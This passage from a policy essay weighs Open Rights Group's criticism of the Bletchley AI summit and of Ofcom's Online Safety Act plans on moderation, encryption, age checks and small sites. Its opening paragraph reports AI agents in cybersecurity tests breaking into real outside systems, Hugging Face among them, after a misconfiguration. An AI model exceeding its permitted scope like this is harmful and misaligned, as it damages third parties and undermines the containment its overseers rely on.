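Loss of control was largely a theoretical concern at the time of the summit. In July 2026, AI agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that hundreds of agents had joined the attack. Anthropic then disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during testing.

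"Speculation" is no longer a fair word for the risk that AI agents will act outside the limits their developers intended. It still reasonably describes forecasts that AI will cause human extinction, because these incidents provide little evidence of how likely that is. Human error contributed to some of the incidents, and none came close to that kind of catastrophe.

The incidents also blur the letter's distinction between present and future risks, because they harmed real organisations "in the here and now", in the letter's words. They strengthen the case for the testing that governments began to organise at Bletchley, but they also show that tests can cause harm if the people running them do not contain the models properly.

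### Where the two sides disagree

The dispute is partly about how large and how near the future risk is. The signatories called it "remote", implying that ministers could give it less attention. Someone who expected dangerous AI agents within a few years would have thought a two-day summit the minimum a government should do. Events since 2023 have favoured the organisers' view of the risk's size and timing.

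The argument that the summit diverted attention from present harms is more evenly balanced. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American campaign group that attended the summit, feared that the event's focus would distract policymakers from harms already under way. There is little sign that the summit stopped work on the DWP model. MPs criticised DWP for not doing enough to understand the effects of machine learning, and the department agreed to publish an analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*. But Britain gained a specialist institute for frontier models and no equivalent for the software its government departments use. ORG's 2026 report proposes an independent authority with enforcement powers to fill this gap.

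Both sides also believe in acting before harm occurs. Sixty-three organisations asked the Home Office in June 2026 to abandon a plan to estimate the ages of children seeking asylum by scanning their faces, according to Foxglove and Human Rights Watch's *UK Home Office should halt AI experiment on children seeking asylum* (2026). The scheme is not due to start until 2027. The campaigners' argument for early action is much the same as the one the summit's organisers made about frontier AI.

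This overlap partly supports the letter's idea that work on present harms lays foundations for the future. ORG's proposals include assessments before deployment, regular audits and compulsory reporting of incidents, which would also be useful for frontier models. But retraining a biased fraud model would not teach anyone how to stop an AI agent from breaking into another company's computers. That requires separate technical work, so the government needs to do both kinds of work.

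The complaint about representation is the strongest part of Burke's case, because it does not depend on how dangerous advanced AI is. Even if the danger is great, workers and benefit claimants have as much at stake as anyone else.

Who sets the rules is still undecided. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate AI, but the Labour MP Allison Gardner wrote in a foreword to ORG's August 2026 report that the promised legislation had not appeared. The following month, ORG launched a petition, *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI* (2026), which asks the new prime minister to ban AI that makes decisions about asylum or welfare. That wording may not cover the systems ORG has criticised most, because officials still make the final decision on asylum claims and refusals of benefit advances.

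## The case against Ofcom's first plans for the Online Safety Act

In *A dangerous precedent for global censorship*, posted by Open Rights Group (ORG) on 4 March 2024, Burke summarised ORG's reply to a consultation on illegal content by Ofcom, the communications regulator, which was planning how to apply the Online Safety Act. Burke wrote that the consultation was too long for small organisations to cope with, that companies would delete lawful posts, that encrypted messaging was at risk, and that age checks were unreliable and intrusive. The title refers to Burke's fear that repressive governments would use the British rules to justify their own censorship.

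### What the Act requires

The Act became law on 26 October 2023. It covers search engines, pornography sites and "user-to-user" services, where people can see what others post. It may apply to more than 100,000 services, many of them based abroad. Each must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to reduce it, and quickly remove any it becomes aware of. Services that children are likely to use must also protect them from some legal material, such as posts encouraging self-harm (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*). Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to block a service.

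Much of the detail is in Ofcom's codes of practice. Ofcom must treat a company that follows the codes as compliant, but companies may comply in other ways. In its first draft, Ofcom proposed trained moderators, simple complaints systems, safety tests for recommendation algorithms and automated detection of known child abuse images. It aimed the most demanding measures at large or risky services.

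### Fifteen weeks to read 1,700 pages

The consultation ran from 9 November 2023 to 23 February 2024, according to Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2023). Reading all 1,700 of its pages in that time meant reading more than 110 a week. Burke argued that this favoured large companies and lobbying groups over small charities, even though the charities were more likely to represent the people the rules would affect most.

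The complaint is fair, but there is no easy remedy. Ofcom did publish chapter summaries. A longer consultation would have delayed the rules, and the Act's supporters already complain that Ofcom has been too slow. Smith (2026) argues in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* that a scheme requiring a regulator to write and consult on dozens of documents was always likely to take years.

### Why companies might delete lawful posts

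Burke argued that free speech would suffer because a company risks a large fine for leaving illegal posts up but not for deleting lawful ones, which gives a moderator who is unsure a reason to delete. Burke said that Ofcom had told companies to balance speed against accuracy without explaining how. The people whose posts were already wrongly removed most often, such as activists, ethnic minorities, queer people and those posting in non-Western languages, would then lose even more posts. Burke gave no figures for this, but moderators who do not know a language or its politics will make more mistakes.

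Ofcom's codes also let companies avoid deciding whether a suspicious post is illegal by removing it for breaking their own terms of service, which may forbid much that the law allows. Open Rights Group called this a "bypass strategy" in its May 2025 report, *How to Fix the Online Safety Act*, and asked Ofcom to stop recommending it.

Open Rights Group's *Ofcom Illegal Harms Consultation* (2023), the full response behind Burke's post, suggested that Ofcom could penalise companies for repeated, serious mistakes or help users get compensation. Open Rights Group also said that people who had taken no part in the original decision should review appeals. It wanted political and religious speech to have protections that the Act reserves for news publishers, including advance notice of a removal, reasons for it and time to respond.

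The final codes, published in December 2024, meet some of these concerns. Large services, and those facing several kinds of risk, should set targets for how quickly and accurately they decide appeals. Any service that reverses a decision to remove a post should restore it where possible and try to stop its software from removing it again, according to Ofcom's *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024). But ORG was still asking for stronger incentives for accuracy five months later.

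The timetable also supports Burke's view that free speech came second. Companies have had to remove illegal content since March 2025, but the Act's special protections for journalism were still on hold in early 2026 because Ofcom had not decided which large platforms they would apply to. The Free Speech Union (2026) complained about this delay. Ofcom published its list of those platforms in July 2026.

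The penalties have been less frightening in practice than on paper. By October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, totalling more than £7 million, but only two providers had paid, a combined £135,000, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's online safety director to a House of Lords committee. Ofcom has concentrated on smaller, risky services, mostly overseas. Large platforms may still delete too much as a precaution, because Ofcom could pursue their British assets.

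It is unclear how much lawful speech the Act has suppressed. In August 2025, after the government banned the group Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation, ORG coordinated a letter warning that platforms might remove lawful posts. The letter, reproduced in Statewatch's *UK authorities must clarify whether Online Safety Act will lead to Palestine* (2025), shows how hard it is to distinguish lawful posts from unlawful ones, but not how often platforms misjudge them.

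### When software moderates

Content moderation has much in common with automated decisions about jobs or benefits, although Burke's post did not connect them. Platforms use software to find and remove posts, and the person affected may not know why.

The simplest method is "hash matching", in which software turns an image into a digital fingerprint and compares it with those of known illegal images. This works well for copies of images already identified. Ofcom went further in its *Statement* (2026) of 16 November, recommending that certain services use software to detect child abuse images nobody has identified before. Such software has to estimate what an image shows, so it is likely to make more mistakes. Ofcom plans to consult next spring on detecting a wider range of harms.

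When a company removes a post by mistake, the user has to notice that it has gone and then appeal. The complaints measures in the 2024 codes require companies to deal with appeals, but not to tell users that they have removed something. Data protection law now entitles people to information about significant decisions made solely by software, but a deleted post will rarely count as significant, except perhaps for someone who earns a living from the account. ORG pointed out that most people never appeal. The safeguards that replaced Article 22 have the same weakness.

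The comparison is limited because delay does a different kind of harm on a platform. When a benefits department delays a decision until an official has checked it, the main harm is the wait, whereas a delay in removing an intimate image harms the victim further because more people see it. The case for a human check before every decision is therefore weaker here, though the case for notice and a proper appeal is just as strong. Ofcom's newer rules on intimate images cover false matches and human review of what the software detects, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*.

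### The case for stricter rules

Ofcom answers its critics mainly by pointing to the scale of the harm. In a survey of 4,097 children aged 11 to 17, 14% said that someone online had asked them for nude or semi-nude pictures. According to Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on intimate image abuse, victims suffer psychological and professional damage, struggle to get the pictures removed, and fear that they will reappear. Each new copy of a child abuse image can also retraumatise the victim.

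Some of the people Burke wanted to protect from wrongful removals are also frequent targets of abuse. Ofcom found that 90% of LGBTQ+ people and 85% of people from ethnic minorities had seen hateful content online, compared with 77% of all adult internet users over a year. Much hateful content is legal, so these figures do not measure breaches of the law, but leaving it up can also drive minorities out of a conversation.

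Child safety groups thought Ofcom's draft was too weak. It fell "far short of what is needed", according to 5Rights Foundation's *Ofcom* (2024), a reply to the same consultation. Another group wanted companies to judge whether content was illegal by the civil standard of proof rather than the stricter criminal one, as Online Safety Act Network's *Annex D* explains. That would catch more illegal posts but also more lawful ones. The UK Government expects platforms to reduce illegal content while respecting privacy and free expression, but this does not settle whether they should err towards removing lawful posts or leaving illegal ones up.

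Burke's argument still holds despite this evidence, because a rule against careless removal would not stop a company from acting quickly in clear cases. The rule would matter most for posts whose legality depends on context.

### Scanning encrypted messages

End-to-end encryption locks a message on the sender's phone so that only the recipient's device can unlock it, and the company that carries the message cannot read it. A company that wants to scan messages can keep a key, but hackers and governments might then obtain it. Alternatively, the company can install software that inspects each message on the phone before encryption, which is called client-side scanning. This leaves the encryption intact, but the conversation is no longer private if the software can report what it finds. Burke therefore wanted Ofcom to state that no available technology could scan users' data without compromising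 strong encryption and privacy.

Burke also cited *Podchasov v. Russia*, a February 2024 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. Russian law required messaging services to store users' communications and help the security services decrypt them. The court ruled that forcing a service to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it would risk weakening security for every user. The ruling is a strong argument against making companies keep a decryption key, but it is less decisive against client-side scanning, because a government could argue that scanning leaves the encryption intact.

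Ofcom had not proposed either method. Its draft excluded private and encrypted communications from hash matching, and Ofcom said none of its proposals would involve breaking encryption. Burke objected partly because Ofcom had labelled encryption a risk factor, and encrypted services still had to meet the Act's safety duties. The final codes made the useful concession that companies need not take down content where this is not currently technically feasible. However, Ofcom will investigate companies that rely on this exception, according to Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom's OSA illegal harms statement*.

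The greater threat to encryption comes from another part of the Act, which lets Ofcom order a service to use approved technology against terrorism and child abuse content. For child abuse content, this power extends to private messages. Ofcom's *Consultation* (2024) set out draft guidance on how it would use the power. WhatsApp, Signal and Element had said they would leave Britain rather than undermine encryption. WhatsApp, at least, is still used there by 61% of children aged 11 to 17, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*.

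The government has since proposed phone software to stop under-18s from creating or sharing nude images, which adults could turn off only by proving their age. In Open Rights Group's *Nudity scanning tech will leave us more exposed* (2026), Burke's former colleague Pam Cowburn warned that giving software deep access to cameras and private messages creates security risks for the children it is supposed to protect.

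### What age checks have achieved

Burke called age verification systems "inaccurate and invasive". ORG's response relied on a 2022 finding by the French data protection regulator that no method combined reliable verification, coverage of the whole population and respect for privacy. The Australian government reached a similar conclusion in 2023. These findings show that every method has faults, but they don't show that children are better off without checks. Burke also worried that the DPDI Bill would weaken protection for the biometric data that some checks collect.

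Ofcom set most of its age-check rules after the illegal harms consultation, and they took effect in July 2025. Over the next six months, 32 services carried out more than 69 million checks, 23 times as many as in the previous six months, according to MLex's *UK age checks expand rapidly but child safety gaps persist, Ofcom says* (2026).

The checks do stop some children. About 8% of children try to reach pornography, and half of those children got only as far as sites with age checks, according to Ofcom's *Age checks helping make online experiences safer for UK children* (2026). But almost half of the pornography services that children visit have no checks, and some of these have gained users while sites that comply have lost them, according to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance*. Enforcement has closed some gaps. Ofcom (2026) fined one pornography provider £730,000, and the site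 then introduced age checks and later blocked British users.

So far there is no sign of a wider benefit. Ofcom found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content in the nine months after the children's duties began, and called this "concerning". In the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), the chair asked witnesses whether the Act could still achieve its aims. Nine months is a short time, but the result is a serious problem for anyone who defends the checks despite their effect on privacy.

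Events have partly confirmed Burke's claim that age checks are inaccurate. Ofcom fined the pornography company AVS £1 million because children could too easily get around its photo-based checks, according to Slaughter and May's *Lessons in online safety*. The regulator also doubts that social media companies can reliably guess users' ages from their behaviour, and has opened an investigation into TikTok. But the stronger methods it recommends include matching faces to identity documents and checking bank records. More accurate checks may therefore be more invasive, and the planned ban on social media for under-16s will make age checks more widespread.

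### Small sites and large platforms

ORG later argued that the Act strengthens the largest platforms. Executive director Jim Killock made this argument in May 2025, more than a year after Burke's post, as did Dia Kayyali and Bernard Keenan, who wrote the report. Burke does not appear to have made it in public, although Burke's complaint about the consultation also concerned the advantage large companies have over small organisations.

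ORG argues that a large company can spread the cost of lawyers, risk assessments and age checks over millions of users, but a volunteer who runs a forum cannot. If the volunteer closes the forum, its members may move to a large platform. ORG thinks the power of these platforms is one reason harmful content spreads, so it expects the Act to worsen the problem it was meant to solve.

Open Rights Group's *Online Safety Act Entrenches Big Tech Market Dominance, New Report Finds* reports that some small sites have closed, including a hamster forum, a local residents' group and a video game that had run for 19 years. Many more could be affected, since the government estimated that 80% of the 25,000 British providers covered by the Act had fewer than ten employees. Ofcom dropped some measures for small, low-risk services from its final codes, but refused to exempt any service from keeping written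 records. Some owners probably closed their sites because they feared fines they were unlikely to face. The closures are harmful, but a handful of examples is not enough to show that large platforms have gained much from them.

ORG wants Parliament to exempt small, low-risk sites and to give users more choice between platforms. It had already asked Ofcom in its 2024 response to promote interoperability, which would help dissatisfied users leave a platform.

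One of ORG's proposals may work against that aim. It favours letting app stores verify age on people's own devices, so that fewer websites collect sensitive data. That would protect privacy, but it would also give Apple and Google, which run the main app stores, more control over access to the internet. It might not satisfy Ofcom either. In May 2026 Pornhub introduced checks that rely on signals from Apple, and in September Ofcom began investigating whether they were effective enough.
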